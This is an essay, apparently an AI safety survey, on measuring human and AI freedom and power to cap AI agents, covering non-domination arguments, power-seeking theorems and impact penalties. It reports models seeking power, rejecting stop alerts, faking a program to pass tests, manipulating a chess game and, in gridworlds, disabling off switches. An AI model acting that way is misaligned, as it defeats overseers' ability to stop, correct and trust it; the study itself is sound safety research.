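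Human bodies at least suggest a sensible level of detail for counting actions. People are in one place at a time, can make only so many movements in a minute, and can't tell very small differences apart. An AI agent has no comparable limits, and almost everything it does resembles Cote's example of the computer screen. Paying ten dollars and paying ten million dollars change a similar number of digits in a bank's records. Carter could reasonably reply that the larger payment has larger foreseeable consequences, such as a new factory, but measuring freedom would then mean forecasting what other people will do with the money.

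The obvious remedy is to describe both sides by the same list of results, such as the rooms each could reach in the three-room example. Cote thinks it is acceptable to choose whatever level of detail suits the purpose, since we often care whether people can criticise their government, not how many sentences they could use to do it. Empowerment, a measure in bits, helps a little because it counts two actions that lead to the same state as one. However, someone still has to decide which states are different, and Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's metric of human power depends on similar choices. A published list of results would probably be the best available basis for a relative cap, but it would compare only the freedoms that somebody had judged important and would omit any dangerous ability not on the list.

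### Asking people how free they feel

The forum post *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes giving a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, the goal of making people feel free, which avoids counting options altogether. Each person would have a score between 0 and 1, perhaps based on a regular question such as "How free do you feel?", and the AI would maximise the total, adjusted for population size.

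The reasoning is that the feeling of freedom sums up everything a person values. People don't feel restricted by their inability to levitate, because it is impossible, or by the law against robbing their neighbours, if they don't want to rob them. They feel restricted when they want something possible and can't have it. This would deal with both the blue bus and beheading examples. The AI would also have to be honest, since otherwise it could raise the scores by secretly drugging people or putting them in a simulation.

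One commenter objected that a person's wishes can conflict over time. Someone might want X very much on Monday, then on Tuesday want to be rid of Y, which X caused. An AI that granted Monday's wish would have used up resources and left the person dissatisfied. The commenter asked whether the AI should give up on such people and spend the resources on a neighbour who would still be happy the next day.

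The author more or less accepted this, replying that the AI would put its effort where it would achieve the most, so people whose wishes kept changing would get less help until they became more consistent. This seems a bad result for a theory of freedom, since Carter's example of money suggests that options are valuable partly because people change their minds. The author could measure freedom over a lifetime instead of a day, but then someone would have to decide how to weigh a person's earlier wishes against later ones.

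The commenter also doubted that people would answer the right question, since they might report how satisfied they are instead of how free. The author agreed that this was a problem and added that the meaning of "free" could change over time. When the commenter raised conflicts between people, the author hoped that the AI could satisfy perhaps 70% of each person's values at first, then 75%, and so on.

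A relative cap could not use these scores. They measure only people, and an AI's answer to the same question would be close to worthless because its developer could train it to give any number.

### Freedom as non-domination

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does. Pettit compares the dominated party to a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes but can still tighten the reins. On this account, people would not be free in a world where an AI could take all their options away, even if they had plenty of options and felt free.

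The agent that keeps the key in the three-room example is in the same position as the rider. While the door is open, the person can reach every room, so a simple count shows no loss of freedom. But on Pettit's view, the person enters room C only with the agent's permission.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about future computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have responded by trying to ensure that such an AI would be friendly. Sparrow argues that humans would still be pets even if the AI treated them kindly.

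Sparrow does not think it is enough for a friendly AI to consult people and do only what they ask. Citizens can be free under a government that listens to them because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Those who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, so people would be protected only by its not wanting to harm them. Sparrow also applies Pettit's test that free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, and expects that people would instead pander to a superintelligence, much as cats and dogs try to please their owners.

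An AI designed so that it could never want to act against human interests might pass. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that its fixed idea of human interests could come to differ from what people actually want. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should question whether to research AI at all.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the argument proves too much, because it also applies to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, which many people would find hard to accept. Luck thinks the mistake is to want as much freedom as possible. In one of Luck's scenarios, a decadent future humanity decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that can overrule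 people and stop the attack seems better than one that can't. Parents also dominate their children, and children would probably be worse off if their parents had no such power.

Luck's reply does not refute the core of Sparrow's argument, since Luck accepts that people would be less free and argues only that this might be worth it. The comparison with God also depends on perfect goodness, whereas an AI would get its values from a company's imperfect training methods. Parents' power over their children is limited too, because parents answer to courts and neighbours and the children eventually grow up. Luck admits to not being particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

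Sparrow's argument is a serious problem for a human floor. Suppose people have ten times as many options as today, and an AI could remove them all in an afternoon. People are well above the floor, yet on Pettit's account everyone is unfree. A higher floor would not help, because the AI would still decide whether people kept what they had.

A relative cap does better, because it rules out the overwhelming power that the argument starts from. If all AI agents together have less power than all people together, people can resist them and switch them off. The cap has to apply to the total, as ank's sum rule does, and it must include power over other people's options. If the door is open and the agent holds the key, the agent and the person can each reach three rooms, so a cap on rooms is satisfied. The difference appears only when the list of options includes shutting the other one out of C, which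 only the agent can do.

A defender of floors could add "overrule the agent" to the things people must always be able to do. This would answer Sparrow, but people's ability to overrule an agent depends on its power, so the floor would then include a relative cap.

Domination also comes in degrees, and Cote tries to measure it by how much would have to change before a person lost an option. Someone whose access to an option depends on an agent's next decision is in a weaker position than someone who would lose it only if several people and a court agreed.

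### An agent's freedom

"Freedom" probably doesn't mean the same thing for an agent as for a person. Sen's approach requires knowing what someone prefers, and an agent's preferences, in the loose sense that applies to software, may change with its next instruction. James Foster has a method for people who don't yet know what they will want. One menu of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference they might turn out to have. If only one preference is possible, this is the same as ranking menus by their best option. If every preference is possible, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only when it contains every option in the other, so very few menus can be ranked. A general-purpose agent that may receive almost any instruction is close to the second case.

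Freedom is even harder to measure when the agent has a fixed goal. An agent that wants only paperclips has no use for most of its options, so it would rate as rather unfree by a measure based on its preferences, even if it controlled the electricity supply. People who want to cap an agent's freedom worry about what it could do to them, whatever it wants. They would therefore want to ignore the agent's preferences when measuring its freedom but pay close attention to people's preferences when measuring theirs, and the two results would not be on the same scale.

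AI agents' lack of a body also makes their freedom harder to measure. Carter's method counts bodily movements, and the nearest equivalent in an agent is a tool call, which may send one email or start a hundred subagents. Treating options as a menu also assumes that taking one means giving up the rest. Someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon probably won't become a concert pianist as well, but an agent that can copy itself can pursue both careers at once.

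A restriction of the same length can also take far more freedom from a person than from an AI agent. *Freedom Is All We Need* suggests that a superintelligence, which does not age, might wait 100 or 500 years to raise its chance of overthrowing humanity from 95% to 99% or more. Fifty years in prison would take away most of what a person could ever do, but an agent paused for fifty years and then restarted might lose very little.

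These differences matter less if the comparison is about who can stop whom. Engineers can test whether people can switch an agent off, take back its money or cut its access to other systems, and whether the agent can do anything similar to people. They don't need to know the agent's goals or how many options it has. Because these tests produce no totals or growth rates, they could support a rule that people must have more power to stop agents than agents have to stop them, but not ank's sum rule or growth rule.

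## Whether agents would press against a limit

A limit on an AI agent is easy to maintain if the agent has no use for what it rules out. If most goals make extra power useful, the limit has to hold even if the agent plans ways around it, and better planners need stronger limits. In many simple mathematical models, most goals favour keeping more options open, which supports a mild version of this worry but doesn't show that agents would go to great lengths to gain power. Language models seldom did so in a large experiment published in 2026, though some often refused an order to stop.

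### Power as an average over goals

A widely used formula comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions that it might have:

power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

where V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per tick, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

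Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the agent's next move takes it into an end state where it stays for good. With one end state in reach, the agent gets 1/2 on average. With two, it picks the better one and averages 2/3. With three, it averages 3/4. With n end states, the average is n/(n + 1), because n random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and only one piece lies above the highest point.

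In the three-room example, an agent that can settle in any room has a power of about 3/4 if it is patient enough to ignore the walking time. If it permanently gives up the key while the door to C is locked, its power drops to about 2/3.

Measured this way, power rises more slowly as the number of reachable end states grows. A person who can reach 9 end states has a power of 0.9, and an agent that can reach 99 has a power of 0.99. A relative cap that allowed agents 10% more power than people would therefore allow this agent to reach eleven times as many end states as the person.

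The result also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one rewarded being shut down, shutdown would be the most powerful state.

### Why most goals favour more options

Turner and colleagues avoid picking one average by taking any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

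Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down, or right, which lets it choose among three other end states. If a reward function favours left, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of the states on the right produces a function that favours right. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many functions favour right as left. In this example, right is the better choice three times out of four, because each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

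The general theorem requires that the futures open to the agent after going right contain a copy of those open after going left. This symmetry condition means that swapping states in pairs would turn every future on the left into a future on the right. The agent must also have no other way into either region. Under these conditions, going right tends to be optimal at any discount factor. Under a similar condition, it also tends to bring more power.

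Few environments are that regular. Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem that applies to more of them, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. For these agents, only the possible end states have to match, not the routes to them. Models usually represent shutdown as a single end state, while an agent that stays on can reach many, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

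The move that brings more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of goals. Power is an average over goals, so a move can score well by being excellent for a minority of them while the alternative is slightly better for most goals.

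These theorems assume an agent that always finds the best policy, which real agents don't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with "retargetability", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect its choice. In the paper's simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, either a ghost kills the player or the player survives and gets a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values the ghost at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, and so chooses death. Swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's makes the agent choose survival. Every setting that leads to death has two such swaps that lead to survival.

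More generally, suppose that every setting that makes an agent choose A has n altered versions that make it choose B, and that no two settings share an altered version. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The theorem doesn't require a clever agent. It applies even to one that picks an ending at random, though not to one that walks into the ghost regardless of its settings.

That exception could apply to an agent built on a language model. Such an agent is highly retargetable, because a user can give it almost any instruction, but its makers may also have trained it to turn down extra power whatever the instruction. If the training worked perfectly, the agent would resemble the one that always walks into the ghost, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorems therefore give reason to expect an agent to press against a limit when its goal alone decides what it does, but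 they leave open whether training can add a reliable exception.

### Which kinds of power a random agent would choose

Tarsney studies the same question with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. In Tarsney's branching trees, each position offers the agent a set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to the final outcomes, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random under three conditions: an assignment of utilities to outcomes stays equally probable if the utilities are shuffled, every pattern of utilities is possible, and the agent almost never likes all outcomes equally.

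Tarsney then compares positions in four ways.

| Relation | Position X gives more power than Y if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | It is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |
| Interiority | X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | It almost surely chooses X |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes Y's lotteries, and more, once someone relabels the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
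| Permuted interiority | X extends Y's lotteries in every direction once someone relabels the outcomes | It is more likely to choose X, but not certain to |

The key is a case of inclusion. Suppose an agent cares only about which of three rooms it ends up in, and can either have the key or be locked out of room C. If agents' preferences are random, a third of them like C best and take the key. The others have no reason to take or refuse it, and if they decide by coin toss, half of them take it too, which makes two thirds of all agents.

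Money and computing power are closer to interiority because, whatever an agent is planning, a little more money may let it shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. If so, every agent with any preferences would take at least a small risk to get the money.

Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because relabelling outcomes can ignore differences the agent cares about. Suppose Y offers a 1/2 chance of outcome P, 1/3 of Q and 1/6 of R. X offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for P, Q and R, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels P and Q turns Y's lottery into the first of X's, so after relabelling, X contains Y's lottery and one more. But an agent that prefers P to Q chooses Y, and an agent that prefers Q to P chooses X, so X is no more likely to be chosen than Y if the two preferences are equally likely.

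Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so perhaps none of these relations applies. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can fix this. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

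An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets 1 by striking out the bad outcome and only 5/6 by boosting a good one. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, gets 1/3 by striking out a bad outcome and 1/2 by boosting the good one. Nobody can tell which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

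A cap on overall power needs a complete ranking of power, since otherwise nobody could tell whether most agents comply. Tarsney's result implies that any ranking will sometimes differ from agents' preferences. If the cap's formula rates the power to boost an option above the power to veto one, an easy-to-please agent could trade a boost for a veto. It would stay under the cap while becoming better at blocking what people want to do. Separate caps on separate abilities, such as spending money and blocking other people's actions, would avoid part of this problem.

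An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. No agent can do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent living among many others of similar strength can't expect to get anywhere near that much power, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what it would do.

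How strongly people must enforce a cap depends on how much an agent could gain by breaking it. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it obeys and 0 if it is caught cheating. If successful cheating would bring 0.6, the agent expects to gain by cheating only when the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If successful cheating would bring near-absolute power and a utility of almost 1, the agent expects to gain even when that chance is just under one half. Moderate enforcement might therefore hold back many agents with limited means but fail against one that could take control of everything.

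An agent can want power without wanting others to have less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An agent could therefore exceed a cap set relative to humans without pushing any human below a guaranteed minimum.

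### From open options to takeover

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue it. The strongest is that many agents are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

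The difference between a mild and a strong tendency to pursue power matters less for a cap than for a forecast of catastrophe. An agent with a mild tendency may have no interest in ruling the world, but it could still exceed a spending limit by ten dollars.

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are only about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power-seeking is also broad enough to include an agent trying to be in the best position to save the whales. A defender can reply that avoiding shutdown is bad enough, since an agent that people can't switch off can probably ignore other limits too.

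Thorstad also imagines adding Dreamland to the model, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough to contain a copy of everything else, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either engineers could make agents safe by teaching them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

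The best reply is probably to count only the differences that an agent might care about. A thousand ways of counting sheep would then be one state, just as shutdown is, while curing a disease and building a factory would still be two. But someone has to decide which differences matter, and measuring anyone's freedom raises the same difficulty.

Thorstad's most serious objection is to the shuffling of values between outcomes. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap these numbers on paper doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have turned out to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. An agent trained on human writing may have learnt enough about morality for the same to be true of it. When Thorstad asked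 the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons.

Turner answers this kind of argument by saying that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. In one small example, from *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), GPT-5 mini failed to compile a program, then read the file of tests and wrote a fake program that would pass them. The model evidently knew what the tests were checking for. This supports Turner's answer for minor cheating, but it is weak evidence that an agent would disempower humanity.

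*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) finds only weak support for expecting a catastrophe, even if we assume that a superintelligence's desires might be random. Gallow could use a billion dollars but doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take to get it. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would also lose time by hoarding resources first.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with random desires, and finds that it is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its desires unchanged and choices that allow more choices later. The bias towards unchanged desires might make Sia resist retraining, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

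A bias towards more choices can work against survival. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper, Gallow gives Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Since roulette can lead to more choices, a Sia with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play. Gallow adds that a bias towards an action doesn't make that action likely. For example, people picking a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but very few will pick 500,000,000.

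Gallow also proved that, for any two complete plans, random desires are equally likely to favour either. A commenter on the draft replied that this is the wrong comparison, because what matters is how many of the best plans share a first move. If one path leads to shutdown and another leads to a choice of three other end states, any two end states are equally likely to be preferred, but an agent would take the second path under three quarters of goals.

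The commenter's example gives an agent a million steps, each of which can change one quantity in the world by 0.01. The agent can spend a step improving its technology, after which each step can change a quantity by 0.1. Its changes can then total almost 100,000, compared with 10,000 without the improvement, so most goals would probably favour improving early. Gallow had replied to an earlier version that power-seeking plans also tend to leave more to chance, and that it is hard to know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then removed chance from the example and kept the number of available actions constant, so that neither bias applied.

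This reply seems right for long tasks where improvements take little effort. Gallow still seems right about the milk example, because an improvement is worth making only if its benefits outweigh the effort before the task ends. An agent that works for weeks on an open-ended goal would therefore press harder against a cap than one that books a table.

### What language models did with the chance of extra power

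A language model's goals aren't chosen at random, so its behaviour has to be tested. Azarm and colleagues had seven models administer a Linux computer isolated from real systems. In each run, a model worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Extra power would have been useful but was never necessary. For example, a model asked to create a user account with read-only access might also give itself full control of the machine.

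The instructions came in four versions. One added no pressure, one warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed less than 70% of its tests, one told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts, and one combined both warnings. Each model did ten runs of each version, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Another AI model acted as judge and flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. The threat of termination didn't raise the rate. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when the threat appeared alone and 2% when there was no warning. As a check, Azarm and colleagues also told one model outright to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it evidently catches obvious cases.

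| Model | Power-seeking, after correction | Acquiring resources, judge's score | Resisting a change of goal, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% |

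Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking, but this figure probably overstates the problem. The model could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started them without being asked, based on guesses about what they required. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination. Grok 4 Fast had a clean record because it stopped working on difficult tasks after four or five turns. GPT-5 mini has the highest score for acquiring resources but one of the lowest overall rates, so the results depend a good deal on the judge's threshold for power-seeking. The judge also did not count unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice, although it would breach a strict cap on permissions.

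For anyone who hopes to limit an agent's running time, the resistance scores are more worrying than the power-seeking rates, which don't include them. During some tasks, the researchers sent the model a security alert telling it to abandon its work, along with a code it had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, arguing that they came from an impostor because they arrived as user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and demanded a signed message, though no system for signing messages existed. An administrator is often right to be suspicious of strange messages, but telling the agent to stop would have failed to enforce a limit in many of these runs, while cutting the power would have worked.

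The tasks were also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about long projects, where extra power should be most useful. Power-seeking may become more common as tasks get harder. Models that needed 16–20 turns sought power in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 1% for those that needed five or fewer, although hallucinations may explain part of the difference. Azarm and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, in which agents told to beat a chess engine manipulated the game when they were losing. All seven models are older than the strongest agents of late 2026. Some agents broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that year.

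Even an agent that oversteps on only 1% of tasks has about an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 independent tasks, so a cap can't rely on the agent's restraint. But these models hid very little, as far as the judge could tell. The average score for concealment was 0.25%, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote openly that it was returning to failed tasks to get its pass rate above 70%. For models like these, an external meter and a person reading the logs would probably catch most breaches.

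## Penalising an agent for changing its own power

An outside limit, such as a spending cap, does not remove an agent's reasons to get past it, so another approach is to build the restraint into the agent's goal. Designers subtract an impact measure from the agent's reward. This is a number for how much an action changes the world, or changes what an agent can do in it. If they get the measure right, the penalty for gaining power is larger than the reward that power brings.

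Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why a penalty can work better than a ban. A robot in a hurry might walk straight through a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette as well. They instead give the agent a total reward of

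r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much that matters. The baseline is the state that would have followed from some imagined course of events, such as the agent doing nothing. Walking round the vase takes only a moment, so a small penalty is enough to make the robot do it, while the omelette is worth the cost of the eggs.

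### Relative reachability

If d measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box to the side, where it could still move the box later, or take a shorter path that wedged the box in a corner for good. Neither push could be exactly undone, so both got the same penalty, and the agent took the shorter path.

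Relative reachability compares access to every state, not just the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is γ to the power of the number of steps that the quickest route takes. It is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never reach. The penalty is

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a world has ten states and distance doesn't matter (γ = 1). If the agent does nothing, it can reach eight of them. If it acts, it loses two of the eight and gains one that was out of reach before. The penalty is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The new state doesn't offset the losses, because the "max" turns every gain into zero. Empowerment, by contrast, could stay the same if an agent destroyed one thing and put another in its place.

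Krakovna and colleagues penalise only losses of reachability because they want to stop an agent from damaging things, and a penalty on gains would also discourage it from improving them. Relative reachability therefore doesn't penalise an agent for gaining power. An agent could acquire every key in a building without penalty, provided that it could still reach everything it could have reached before.

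The exact measure also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the distance between every pair of states. The three-room example has 84 states and so about 7,000 pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty that also covers gains in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They worry that designers will give an agent a slightly wrong goal and notice only later. Correcting the goal won't help if the agent has already made the right one unachievable. Nobody can write down the right goal, but an action that ruins it probably ruins many other goals too. Breaking a factory's machines, for example, hinders anyone who wants to make something there.

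The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer picks some auxiliary goals. They can be random, and the agent never has to pursue them.
2. For each action a, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the best discounted total it could get on auxiliary goal i if it took that action now and then pursued only that goal.
3. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing (∅), and adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses.
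4. It divides the sum by the total it could get after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter, and multiplies by a constant, λ.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) ÷ (sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

Suppose an office agent needs a report from a locked folder. It can take the administrator's password and get the report immediately, which earns a reward of 1, or it can ask a colleague to send the report, which is slower and earns 0.8. There are three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.5. These numbers are invented.

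| Action | Task reward | Attainable: reading files | Attainable: making payments | Attainable: tidying its own folder | Total change ÷ 10 | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the password | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Ask a colleague | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Without the penalty, the agent takes the password. Once λ exceeds one third, it asks a colleague instead. If λ exceeds 8, the penalty for asking outweighs the benefit, and the agent does nothing. If the penalty counted only losses of power, it would not apply to taking the password, because doing so takes no power away from the agent.

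Turner suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that this works only if there is a safe and useful range between "does nothing" and "does harm", and if people can tell when the agent has left it. They may not be able to tell, because an agent may foresee long-term effects that its overseers don't.

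The main reason for penalising gains is to deter an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose people are about to shut an agent down. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch therefore increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Even the full penalty can miss this if it is calculated only one step ahead. An agent that waits one tick can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting hardly seems to reduce its prospects. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every tick the agent stays on, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1. The penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down. To fix this, Turner simulates several idle ticks after each choice and compares the results.

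### What counts as doing nothing

Both measures depend on a baseline, and each of the three usual choices has its own problem.

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. But the world changes without the agent, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes, even when other people choose them, which makes it a poor way to protect freedom. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties therefore took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 was ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

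Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it can make the agent undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Many of the penalised agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel note that an agent should sometimes undo its actions. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because people may now rely on it.

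The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised only once for each change, when it makes it, so it has no reason to reverse the change later. However, doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline, but this kind of default has to be defined separately for each task. Another candidate is handing every decision to a human, which would keep the car on the road. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that standard.

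The baseline that prevents offsetting penalises an agent only once for gaining power. This is also a weakness if the purpose is to limit power, because a cap needs something closer to a continuing penalty. Suppose extra computing power would earn an agent 0.01 more reward per tick. With γ = 0.99, that is worth 1 in total, so the agent will acquire the extra power whenever the one-off penalty is below 1, and then keep it without further penalty. The never-acted baseline would penalise the agent again on every tick while it had the extra power.

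### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner tested the penalty in five gridworlds. The agent had to reach its goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a human, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt or stopping a pallet on its way to a human. The penalty used thirty random auxiliary goals by default, though five were enough.

| Version of the agent | What it did wrong |
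|---|---|
| No penalty | Wedged the crate, bumped into the human, disabled the switch |
| Full penalty, stepwise baseline | Nothing |
| Full penalty without simulated idle ticks | Disabled the switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Disabled the switch, stopped the pallet |
| Never-acted baseline | Put the vase back |
| Penalty on losses only | Disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Disabled the switch, put the vase back |

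Turner thinks relative reachability would also have passed if it had used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so these two choices seem to matter more than which quantity the penalty tracks.

These worlds had only dozens of states, while SafeLife, a much harder test, has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules, so one careless move can set off a chain of changes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described impact measures as not ready for worlds of this size. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried one anyway in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the world into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

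The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns, which its reward ignored. In the easiest task, the penalised agent caused 28% as much disturbance as an agent trained by the same method without the penalty. In a more crowded version, it caused 63% as much and earned less reward. In a task about removing cells, it still caused about three-quarters as much. The penalty worked best in a world where new cells kept appearing at random. The penalised agent caused 39% as much disturbance there and earned 11% more reward.

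A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more in some of the static worlds. In the world with new cells, it usually left the agent wandering without earning anything.

Surprisingly, one arbitrary auxiliary goal was enough. Turner suspects this is because destroying patterns makes most goals harder at once. But adding more auxiliary goals did not reliably help, and nobody has explained why well. The experiments also measured only damage to the agent's surroundings, so they are evidence that the penalty reduces such damage, but much weaker evidence that it would stop a capable agent from accumulating power.

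### From small worlds to language models

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures still work only in simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the environment's full state. An agent with a web browser, for example, can observe very little of the world it affects.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the agent's beliefs in place of the true state, and penalises changes in how well the agent expects the auxiliary goals to be served. This penalty is one of five parts of the agent's objective. It ranks below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above only the task. The parts are weighted so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a breach of the safety parts. Nayebi proved that if the agent learns all five parts accurately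 enough, the chance of a breach stays below a known bound. However, Nayebi says that existing signals for honesty and impact work up to only about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and that agents working for hours with tools will need much richer training data.

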